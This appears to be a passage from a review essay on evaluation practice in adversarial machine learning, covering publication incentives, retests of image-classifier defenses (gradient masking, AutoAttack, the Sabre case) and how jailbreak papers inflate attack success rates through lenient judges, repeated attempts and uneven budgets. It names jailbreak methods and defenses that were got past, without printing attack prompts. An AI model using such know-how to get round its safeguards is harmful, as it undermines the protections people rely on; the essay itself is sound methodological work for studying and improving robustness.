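The lab with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as much as the lab with 75, mostly because it gets more false positives, which count toward its output like any other result. Working faster explains only a small part of the difference.

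At each step, one lab closes, usually an older one, and a successful lab founds a new one with nearly the same methods. All labs started with an effort of 75, and average effort fell toward the minimum.

Smaldino and McElreath then gave labs credit for repeating other labs' studies and penalized a lab whose result failed to replicate by 100 times the value of the original publication. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. Replication could make careful labs better off on average, but the highest-ranked labs were still careless ones that had escaped detection by luck, and they had the most influence on the next generation.

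They expect the argument to hold wherever negative results are harder to publish or lower effort increases output. Both conditions are plausible for attack papers. A jailbreak that fails on every model is hard to publish, and researchers save time by not reading the chatbot's replies themselves. Low effort would lead to a lenient judge, weak comparisons or a convenient threat model more often than to a statistical fluke.

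Their own evidence comes from the social and behavioral sciences. In 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%, and it showed no sign of improvement despite repeated warnings. For adversarial machine learning, the evidence is indirect. Zhang cites surveys that found recurring problems, including non-adaptive tests and cherry-picked threat models. Selection could explain why these problems persist, but so could a lack of training or the difficulty of testing properly. A better test would be to score the evaluations in several years of attack papers, then check whether labs with weaker evaluations publish more and place more students in research jobs.

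### Rando's case against one more jailbreak

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, who works in the field, describes researchers taking models they already know are vulnerable to some method, changing the method slightly and reporting a success rate 5% higher. Rando compares this to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. The small gains from new jailbreaks don't seem to matter much even to other researchers, who by Rando's account still test robustness with GCG, an early automated jailbreak, rather than its slightly better successors.

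*Do not write that jailbreak paper* gives research on buffer overflows as a healthier example. A buffer overflow is a software flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. After the classic paper on exploiting this flaw, researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers on further variants. According to Rando, the important later work either found fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or built defenses against it.

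Rando wants the main conferences to accept jailbreak papers only if they break systems that their developers claim are robust, or study new kinds of threat and product. A new fictional scenario that tricks a chatbot wouldn't be enough, because researchers already know that role-play can work. A small change that gets around a patch wouldn't be enough either. The proposal would make attack papers harder to publish while keeping the standard for defense papers high.

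In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando records three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees that this is difficult but thinks that reflection and outside advice improve the choice of project.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would rather see those people work on more promising problems.
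- Systems are becoming more robust, so the field may be making progress. Rando credits most of this to closed products with many components around the model, and warns that every system has still been broken in some way.

The reply about reviewers is the most relevant to incentives, because reviewers can change the reward for writing an extra paper. If that paper still helps someone get a job, asking people in a blog post not to write it leaves the reward unchanged.

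*Claudini* partly supports the reply about incremental work. Its agents did much better with the full library of 33 methods than when they started from GCG alone, so the many small variants contained useful ideas. But it also strengthens Rando's case, because if an automated search can find the next small gain, a human-written paper that offers only that has become less valuable.

### Do threats have to be mapped first?

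Zhang adds several explanations that have little to do with how long a paper takes. An attack paper tells a clear story about a trusted system that fails, while a defense paper reports that a method withstood the attacks tried against it, a result that a later paper may overturn. An attack can still be seen as a discovery after developers fix the weakness, but a broken defense looks like a mistake. Defenses can also interfere with each other. For example, a method that improves robustness may weaken privacy, which gives reviewers another reason to ask for more tests.

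Favorable test conditions help attacks too. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending updates instead of their private data. Some attacks try to reconstruct the data from the updates, and Zhang notes that they often work best when an update comes from a single training example. A defense also has to work under more realistic conditions.

The number of published defenses may also understate how many exist. Companies often keep their protections secret, while outside researchers who find a weakness have strong reasons to publish it. Part of the surplus of attack papers could therefore reflect what people choose to publish rather than how much they work on attacks and defenses.

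These explanations are plausible, but Zhang supports them mostly with examples and remarks from other surveys. To show that reviewers favor attacks, someone would need to compare acceptance rates for attack and defense submissions of similar quality.

Zhang also considers the view that a focus on attacks is appropriate, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and a defense built too early may address the wrong threat. Attack research can also reduce alarm. Zhang cites a survey by Du and colleagues which found that some data-reconstruction attacks in federated learning are weaker than earlier papers suggested.

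Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years cataloging adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft, so another attack on these topics probably adds less than a better defense would. This argument is good for well-studied topics but weaker for new kinds of AI system, where nobody yet knows what the main threats are. Zhang also argues that if the surplus of attack papers were only a temporary result of early exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured. But the widening gap Zhang cites doesn't show that the ratio of attacks to defenses rose.

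Zhang accepts that the right balance between attack and defense papers may vary by topic, and that the main shortage may not be of defense papers. Some defenses have already been proposed but slow a system down, cost too much or require hardware changes. More defense papers wouldn't solve that problem, though money for engineering and deployment might.

### The attackers that researchers study and the ones companies meet

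If researchers choose targets partly for convenience, the literature should cover convenient targets better than common ones. The review by Apruzzese and colleagues is consistent with this. Of the 88 papers they reviewed from 2019 to 2021, 72% focused on attacks. Researchers tested only deep learning in 89% of the papers and used image data in 63%, while only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27% didn't mention costs or economics. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound and that the problem is what the papers collectively leave out.

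To see what real attackers do, researchers examined a commercial detector that checks screenshots of web pages for signs of phishing. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 or so were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

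The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks. Attackers had blurred the logo on 23 of them, cropped images on 20 and left out the company name on 16. These tricks don't require the calculations that researchers use to create adversarial examples, but Apruzzese and colleagues can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. Although the study shows that simple tricks are common, it can't show that sophisticated attacks are rare, because a phishing page that the detector rated as safe with high confidence would never have reached the analysts.

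Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by how many times it queries the model, which can mislead because it leaves out labor. In a 2021 phishing competition, the winning team of two needed 320 queries and finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. For a criminal who pays for labor, the attack with more queries could easily be cheaper.

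Later evidence on this gap is patchy. Eykholt and colleagues looked at four cases in MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. In three, security researchers had found or demonstrated the weakness. Only the fourth involved criminals, two people who used photographs and a deepfake app to fool a facial recognition system in China as part of a tax fraud. This is consistent with attackers using simple tools, but it is only one case.

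*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews about 34 works on a newer topic, attacks on AI systems that search the web and write reports. Researchers used simulated or offline data in about 56% of these works and tested on the real web in 32%. They set out to propose a defense in only 5 works, or 15%. The 32% is higher than the 20% that Apruzzese and colleagues found, but the sample is small, and testing on the live web is much easier than getting access to a bank's fraud detector or a company's spam filter.

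## Defense papers whose claims failed when retested

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers retested dozens of published defenses against adversarial examples and found nearly all of them weaker than their papers had reported. Several gave no protection at all. Usually the original test had failed to break the defense because of flaws in the attack itself, and the developers concluded that the model was robust.

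### Why a weak test flatters a defense

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, and it can be far too high. Suppose researchers attack a defended model on 100 images and it still labels 60 correctly, so their paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Someone then runs a better attack on the same model, and it labels only 5 correctly. The first count was accurate, but the true figure is at most 5%. It could be zero, because a third attack might succeed on those 5 images too.

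Weaker attacks can still add information. If the first attack fooled the model on 3 of the 5 images that survived the second, only 2 images survived both, and the true figure is at most 2%. In general:

true robust accuracy ≤ share surviving every attack tried ≤ share surviving the best single attack

This is why Carlini and colleagues advise authors to count survivors image by image instead of quoting the lowest of several averages.

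In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on one published defense. The model's accuracy was 89.48% under one and 0% under another.

Mistakes in testing nearly always favor the defense. If the attack code has a bug, stops too early or uses poor settings, it fools the model on fewer images and the defense looks better. The main exception is a bug that lets the altered images exceed the budget ε. Researchers also have little reason to look for errors when their defense scores well, just as attack researchers have little reason to question a high success rate.

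### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers rely on the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient masking makes this information useless to the attacker, so the usual search for adversarial examples fails even though they still exist.

For example, suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A graph of the rounded value against the original climbs overall, but in flat steps. The gradient measures the slope at a single point, so it is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow.

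Masking can also happen by accident. With the most common measure of error, the gradient shrinks toward zero as p, the probability the model gives to the correct answer, approaches 1. Multiplying a model's internal scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it can push p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published model whose scores were already large enough to cause this. An attack based on the common error measure left its accuracy at 79.67%, but all four attacks together brought it down to 40.22%. The model's original paper had avoided this problem and reported 43.17%.

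Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

- A crude one-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many small steps.
- A black-box attacker does better than a white-box attacker, who has all the same information and more.
- Random changes fool the model where gradient-based attacks fail.
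- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success, or some images survive even with no limit on the changes.

The last sign is that the model still does well when the attacker can change the images without limit. Such an attacker could replace every photograph with the same gray square, so the attack must not be working.

### The first retests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods that try to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The methods came from the first seven papers on the subject. Six of the ten performed much worse than reported even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. Against attacks designed for each detector, five methods gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

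One of the detectors caught 98.5% of adversarial digits from an attacker who was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed against an undefended model. Carlini and Wagner later regretted including the unaware attacker without a clearer warning, because they had meant only to show that some detectors fail even this very easy test. They ask other researchers, in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, not to cite their earlier paper as support for testing against such an attacker.

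Athalye and colleagues then examined nine papers from ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. The table shows four of the six.

| Defense | Test images | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
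| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning up each image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Rebuilding or compressing each image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding each image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues couldn't break relied mainly on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it learns to label them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The pixel-coding defense kept less under the same perturbation budget, so adding pixel coding to adversarial training had made the model less robust.

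The pixel-coding paper's own results were already a warning sign, because accuracy fell to 67% under a black-box attack, well below the 80% it reported under a white-box attack.

Complete source code was available for only four of the nine papers, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

### Authors who tried to break their own defenses

Including adaptive attacks in defense papers was an obvious remedy, but it did not solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues retested 13 defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and found that all 13 were weaker than claimed.

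One of the 13, called k-Winners Take All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers chose this method to make gradients useless. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 0.16% in the retest. Another defense, a detector that had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks, caught none of the new ones.

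Ten of the 13 papers had included an adaptive attack, Carlini notes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), a blog post about the project. But the authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. In slides for a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini had already called such tests "cargo cult evaluations", meaning that authors carry out the steps of a security test without seriously trying to break the defense.

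Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all 13 defenses. All but one group, which didn't respond to the first message, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The retests show that the original tests didn't support the reported numbers, but Tramèr and colleagues say this doesn't mean the ideas behind the defenses are worthless.

### One test for every defense

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. A month later, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses.

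"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, including 8 that lost more than 30 points. In the worst case, it fell from 64.25% to zero.

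Most of the other losses were modest. Among the 46 models in the main results table, the median loss is about 4 points. A reader in 2020 could therefore have expected a typical published number to be a few points too high, though roughly one in four in this sample had a much larger error. The abstract's statement that accuracy was "often" more than 10% lower makes the typical error sound bigger than it was.

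AutoAttack also produces only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A poor result is therefore enough to show that a defense is weak, but a defense that does well may still fail against a tailored attack. Croce and Hein tested a model that used k-Winners Take All, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defense, and it reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The two models were probably not identical, since the reported figures differ slightly, but the gap is still large.

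### Sabre

In 2024, six years after Athalye and colleagues explained gradient masking, IEEE S&P accepted a paper on Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of an input before classification. The paper claimed that Sabre was about three times as robust as the best existing methods. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that the test code replaced a usable gradient with a much worse estimate. After Carlini corrected one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

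Some of Sabre's published results should have raised suspicion. On a set of spoken commands, it was 83.57% accurate with no attack and 95.68% accurate under attack. In another test, it kept about 92.66% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid gray. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 evaluation checklist and images of the paper.

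Sabre's authors accepted that the first correction broke the defense, then released three revised versions:

- The second version added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. With that fixed, attacks succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained. On MNIST they succeeded only 21% of the time, but that was worse than the 13% an earlier paper had reported for rounding alone.
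- The third version rounded in a different way, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini broke it on the day its code and model came out, again reducing accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10.
- The fourth version removed the rounding. Under the standard attack its accuracy rose to 100%, although the original paper had reported 93%. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps cut this to 4%.

In their reply, the authors said they had understood an "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input. They had left attacks designed against Sabre itself for future work. They also argued that accuracy could rise under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and they objected to using a language model to judge research.

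Filtering might explain why weak attacks raise accuracy, but it can't justify the robustness claim, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged when an attack would make the model more accurate.

### How many defenses fail?

The retests don't give a failure rate for the field, because none of the researchers drew a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues looked for defenses that illustrated different ideas. Croce and Hein could test only papers with usable models or code, and several authors didn't reply or had nothing to provide. Carlini's paper on Sabre covers a single defense, which had visible warning signs.

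The selection of papers for retesting could bias the results in either direction. Researchers who want to break something may choose papers that look weak, which would make defenses in general seem worse than they are. But authors who share their code may also be more careful than those who don't, which would make defenses seem better than they are. Adding up the retests doesn't help, because some defenses appear in more than one.

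Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete count, since they covered every eligible paper at one conference. Their figure of seven out of nine describes uncertified white-box defenses at ICLR 2018 well, but it doesn't cover certified defenses or papers from later years.

### Where the leaderboard stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of Croce and Hein's work, now runs AutoAttack on the models it lists. It restricts which kinds of model can enter because some designs defeat automatic tests. It also invites researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, to catch defenses fitted too closely to AutoAttack, and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

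*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the 98 models on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which date from 2018 to 2024. The attacker may change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under AutoAttack, the most robust model classifies 75.28% of images correctly, up from 59.53% for the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test with the same limit.

Bunzel argues that papers also make defenses look better by leaving out a comparison with an undefended model. The top defended model on the leaderboard is 93.6% accurate when nobody attacks it, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5%. Across the leaderboard, defended models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models with the same or a similar design. This average is approximate because Bunzel had an exact match for fewer than half of the models.

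Weak tests are also a problem for language model defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues got past recent defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Why reviewers kept accepting these papers

In the 2020 blog post, Carlini gives three reasons. Testing a defense properly is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. There are too few qualified reviewers. Finally, authors gain nothing by breaking their own work, because if they spend six months building a defense and then break it, they are left with a negative result that conferences don't want.

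Because qualified reviewers are scarce, some bad defenses would get through by luck even if those reviewers caught every flawed paper they saw. Carlini estimates that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received between 50 and 100 defense papers at the time. Suppose a conference gets 75 and randomly assigns three reviewers to each, and half of its reviewers can't judge a robustness test. About nine papers will then have no qualified reviewer.

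Carlini adds that reviewers accepted defenses only if they promised high accuracy under every threat model, and rejected good papers with narrower claims. The paper on Sabre similarly complains that claims of near-perfect robustness are more tempting to accept than claims of a small improvement.

In Croce and Hein's main table, the two highest reported robust accuracies among CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack these fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, both below the 44.04% of a 2018 model that used ordinary adversarial training. A reviewer who preferred the highest reported numbers would therefore have picked two defenses that were less robust than the existing method.

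In slides for a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini says that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses when they tried hard, yet kept publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. Too few people were willing or required to use the testing methods that already existed.

### Have reviewers become too suspicious?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the retests have made reviewers too hard on defenses. They say reviewers now suspect weak evaluations without evidence, and authors can't run convincing new tests during the short review period, so their papers are rejected. Eventually, they say, researchers lose interest in defenses.

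Reviewers have good grounds to doubt a paper that merely reports having tried an adaptive attack, because Tramèr and colleagues broke ten defenses whose authors had already tried such attacks. The two rejected ICLR papers that Eykholt and colleagues cite don't settle whether reviewers were wrong to reject them. If both defenses would have failed a retest, the reviewers made the right decision but explained it poorly.

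Defense authors have a better case when they object to how reviewers express their doubts. A reviewer who suspects gradient masking can request a specific test, such as an attack with a much larger budget or a comparison of white-box and black-box attacks, and authors can run many of these checks quickly. But if a reviewer just demands a stronger attack without suggesting one, authors don't know what to run. Carlini and colleagues warn against applying their own checklist mechanically, and note that some of the strongest defenses don't satisfy every item on it.

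Retesting defenses that conferences rejected for inadequate adaptive testing could show whether reviewers are turning down sound work. If many held up, Eykholt and colleagues would be right that the standard is too strict.

Both sides want conferences to accept defenses that claim protection only under limited, realistic conditions, so they disagree less than it seems. They differ more over AI-Guardian, a defense that IEEE S&P accepted in 2023 despite serious flaws. Carlini sees it as an example of reviewers missing obvious problems. Eykholt and colleagues point out that after publication its developers worked with the people who broke it and improved the defense, which might not have happened if the reviewers had rejected it. But reviewers could have accepted the paper and still asked for a narrower claim in place of an inflated number.

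## How attack papers overstate their success rates

Most jailbreak papers report the attack success rate (ASR) as their main result. Researchers can raise it without improving the attack by using a lenient judge, allowing more attempts or choosing favorable model settings. They can also make a new attack look better than older ones by giving the older ones fewer resources. Retests have found examples of each of these practices in published work.

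### What the rate counts

Suppose researchers send a model n forbidden requests, q₁ to qₙ, and allow up to K attempts at each. Call the model's reply to request i on attempt t yᵢₜ. The judge J scores a reply 1 if it counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ), with t running from 1 to K

The maximum equals 1 if any of the K replies passes, so an attack that fails 99 times on a request and passes once gets full credit for that request. The formula also leaves out the model settings that affect the replies, including the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the temperature (how random the replies are) and the maximum length of a reply.

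### Three judges, three rankings

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies gives each reply a risk score. A language-model judge, Qwen3-30B, checks whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is.

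| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource-languages attack ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the language-model judge. PAP ranks second to last under keyword matching and first under the language-model judge. Researchers could present either attack as the best by choosing which judge to use.

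Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final replies from one of the models tested with the low-resource-languages attack and found that 31 just repeated the request in English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successful attacks.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. They may use different definitions of success, or the same definition with different errors. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while the language-model judge found 56 in 150. Either the classifier missed real successes or the language model counted failures as successes, and finding out which would require independent human labels for the same replies. Nguyen and colleagues had no such labels, and nobody had checked how accurate Qwen3-30B is as a judge.

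Two details of the experiment also complicate the comparison. When an attack produced several replies, a separate scoring model picked the one that the classifier saw, so a low success rate could result from a bad pick instead of a strict classifier. Qwen3-30B helped run PAP, the attack it then ranked first. That might have given PAP an advantage, although PAIR also used Qwen3-30B and scored only 20.7% with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

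### Empty answers counted as successes

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed how often judges give credit for useless replies. They started with a paper by Yong and colleagues, which reported that an attack using low-resource languages succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The example reply in that paper was cut off partway, and seemed to show GPT-4 giving dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues reran the attack and read the full replies, they found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

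They then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Keyword matching scored the replies 0.484 higher than people did on average. Its ranking of the attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394), so attacks that people rated highly tended to rank low. Four language-model judges from earlier papers scored 0.15 to 0.35 too high. The new StrongREJECT judge, whose written instructions Nguyen and colleagues later gave to Qwen3-30B, scored only 0.012 too high.

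Success rates are overstated partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality under a jailbreak can't be due to refusal. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. A judge that only checks for refusals therefore tends to give higher scores to attacks that make answers worse.

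Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored well below the figures in their original papers. But when Souly and colleagues took the best jailbreak for each request, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three safety-trained models they tested. Taking the highest of 37 scores also picks up some of the judge's errors, but those errors would have to be very large to explain averages this high. So although the papers exaggerated what single attacks could do, the models were still easy to break for someone willing to try many.

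Judges still overcounted successful attacks after a better one, StrongREJECT, came out in 2024. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 replies from four open models after a trained version of StrongREJECT had flagged all the replies as harmful. The paper reports that people found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. If the counts are right, nearly four in five flags were false alarms. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

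Those accuracy figures come only from flagged replies. The judges would score higher on a sample of all replies, because most replies to jailbreaks are plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the flagged replies determine the attack success rate (ASR), particularly for an attack such as Best-of-N, which tries a request up to 10,000 times and counts as successful if any one of the replies is flagged.

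### How attempts add up

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 90 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. A paper that counts the attack as successful when any of the 90 attempts works can therefore report an attack success rate of about 60%.

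That assumes every request is equally hard. If half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can't succeed, the average is still 1%, but 90 attempts at each request give an ASR of only 42%. The average success rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to predict the success rate over many attempts.

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successful. With 50 attempts per request and independent errors, the measured attack success rate would be 39.5% for an attack that never works.

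To test the effect of repetition without a jailbreak, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at their software's default temperature. With one reply per request, all three judges had found no successes. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language-model judge. A manual reading found at least one success on about 42% of the requests, which they call an informal estimate. If it is roughly right, repetition alone did produce harmful answers, but most of the other successes under keyword matching were false.

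A jailbreak that gets 100 attempts should have to beat 100 plain repetitions of the request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2-7B 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

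The two studies did not use identical judges, so the five-point gap means little. Some of the 83% may also be judge error, since Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent replies even at a moderate temperature. Even so, Chu and colleagues compared their jailbreaks with a single plain request, which succeeded 31% of the time on this model, and this made the jailbreaks look much more useful than they were.

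### Rankings at equal budgets

Changing the number of attempts can also change which attack scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues first tested two methods on the model Vicuna with each method's usual settings. Rewriting, which could draw up to 25 replies in five separate searches, scored 64%, while DeepInception, with one reply, scored 32%. When they allowed each method at most five replies per request, Rewriting scored 16% and DeepInception scored 66%.

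The reply limit may not be the only cause of the reversal, because Rewriting also went from five searches to one, and each search builds on its earlier attempts. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each reply, five replies would give DeepInception a score of 85%. Its measured score was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

In a larger test, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave black-box jailbreaks the same number of calls to the target model. It retested 11 attacks, most of them with up to 100 calls per request. On one version of Llama 3.1, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N with five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) but a lower one with 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). A paper that reported only one of these budgets would not have shown that the ranking reversed.

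When He and colleagues averaged results over five models and compared eight of the attacks, ReNeLLM came first at every budget they listed, from one call to 100, but PAIR's rank changed with the budget. It was eighth with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also need different amounts of computing, because many automated attacks use a second language model to help write their prompts. To reach a 60% success rate on the same version of Llama, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and about 17 to its helper, while PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and about 7 to its helper. An attacker who fears an account ban would prefer ReNeLLM, and one who pays for the helper's computing time might prefer PAIR.

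He and colleagues also introduce a new attack, which has the highest average in their final comparison. They used a different judge for that comparison, so one older attack, CodeAttack, has scores from both judges on the same 100 requests. It scored 89% and 82% on two models with the first judge, and 86% and 76% with the second. These gaps of three and six points are much smaller than those Nguyen and colleagues found, so two language-model judges can give fairly close totals on some attacks, though they could still disagree about individual replies.

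### Model settings

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable than others. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 combinations of settings, drawing 49 replies to each request under every combination. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

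Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests, but gave others a small chance where they had had almost none. These changes roughly cancel out for an attacker who tries once, but the higher temperature helps one who keeps trying. Over 49 tries, a request whose chance of success rises from zero to 2% per try goes from never succeeding to succeeding at least once 63% of the time.

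An attack's success rate also depends on its own settings, including which helper model it uses. When He and colleagues replaced the helper model with another of similar size, AutoDAN's average success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.0% on the same requests. The success rates of the other six attacks that used a helper changed by about five points at most. Someone comparing a new attack with AutoDAN could therefore change the gap between them by about 21 points by choosing a different helper for AutoDAN.

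### Gains smaller than the noise

Rando complained about jailbreak papers that report gains of 5%. On a test set of 50 requests, a gain of five percentage points means the attack succeeded on only two or three more requests.

If the true success rate is p and the n requests are a random sample, the standard error of the measured rate is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.07

If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured on a sample of 50 requests will be more than 7 points off about a third of the time, just because of which requests are in the sample. For the difference between two such attacks with independent errors, the standard error is 10 points, twice the size of a 5-point gain. Each attack would have to be tested on about 800 requests for a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors.

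Testing two attacks on the same requests makes their success rates easier to compare, because a hard set of requests lowers both. Researchers can then compare the attacks using only the requests where one attack succeeded and the other failed. Readers can't make this comparison themselves unless the researchers publish results for each request.

Reporting only the best of several attack variants also inflates the success rate. Suppose researchers test ten variants on 50 requests each, and all ten have a true success rate of 50%. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest result is on average about 1.54 standard errors, or 11 points, above the true rate. The paper would report 61% for an attack no better than the rest. When the variants are tested on the same 50 requests, their errors are correlated, so the overstatement is usually smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, it is just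 under 8 points, which is still more than the gain Rando describes. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Souly and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, their 313 requests give an attack's average score to within about 5 points with 90% confidence. The reversal between TAP and Best-of-N came from 200 requests. If we treat the errors as independent, TAP's 17-point lead with five calls is more than three standard errors, but Best-of-N's 4.5-point lead with 100 calls is slightly less than two. I trust the first result more, though Best-of-N also led by 7 points with 100 calls when He and colleagues averaged over five models and a different set of requests.

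These calculations account only for the choice of requests. Many attacks involve chance, so a second run on the same requests can give a different score. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full experiment only once and do not claim that their differences are statistically significant.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only under two conditions. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Enrolling more patients would reduce the noise but would not make the comparison fair.

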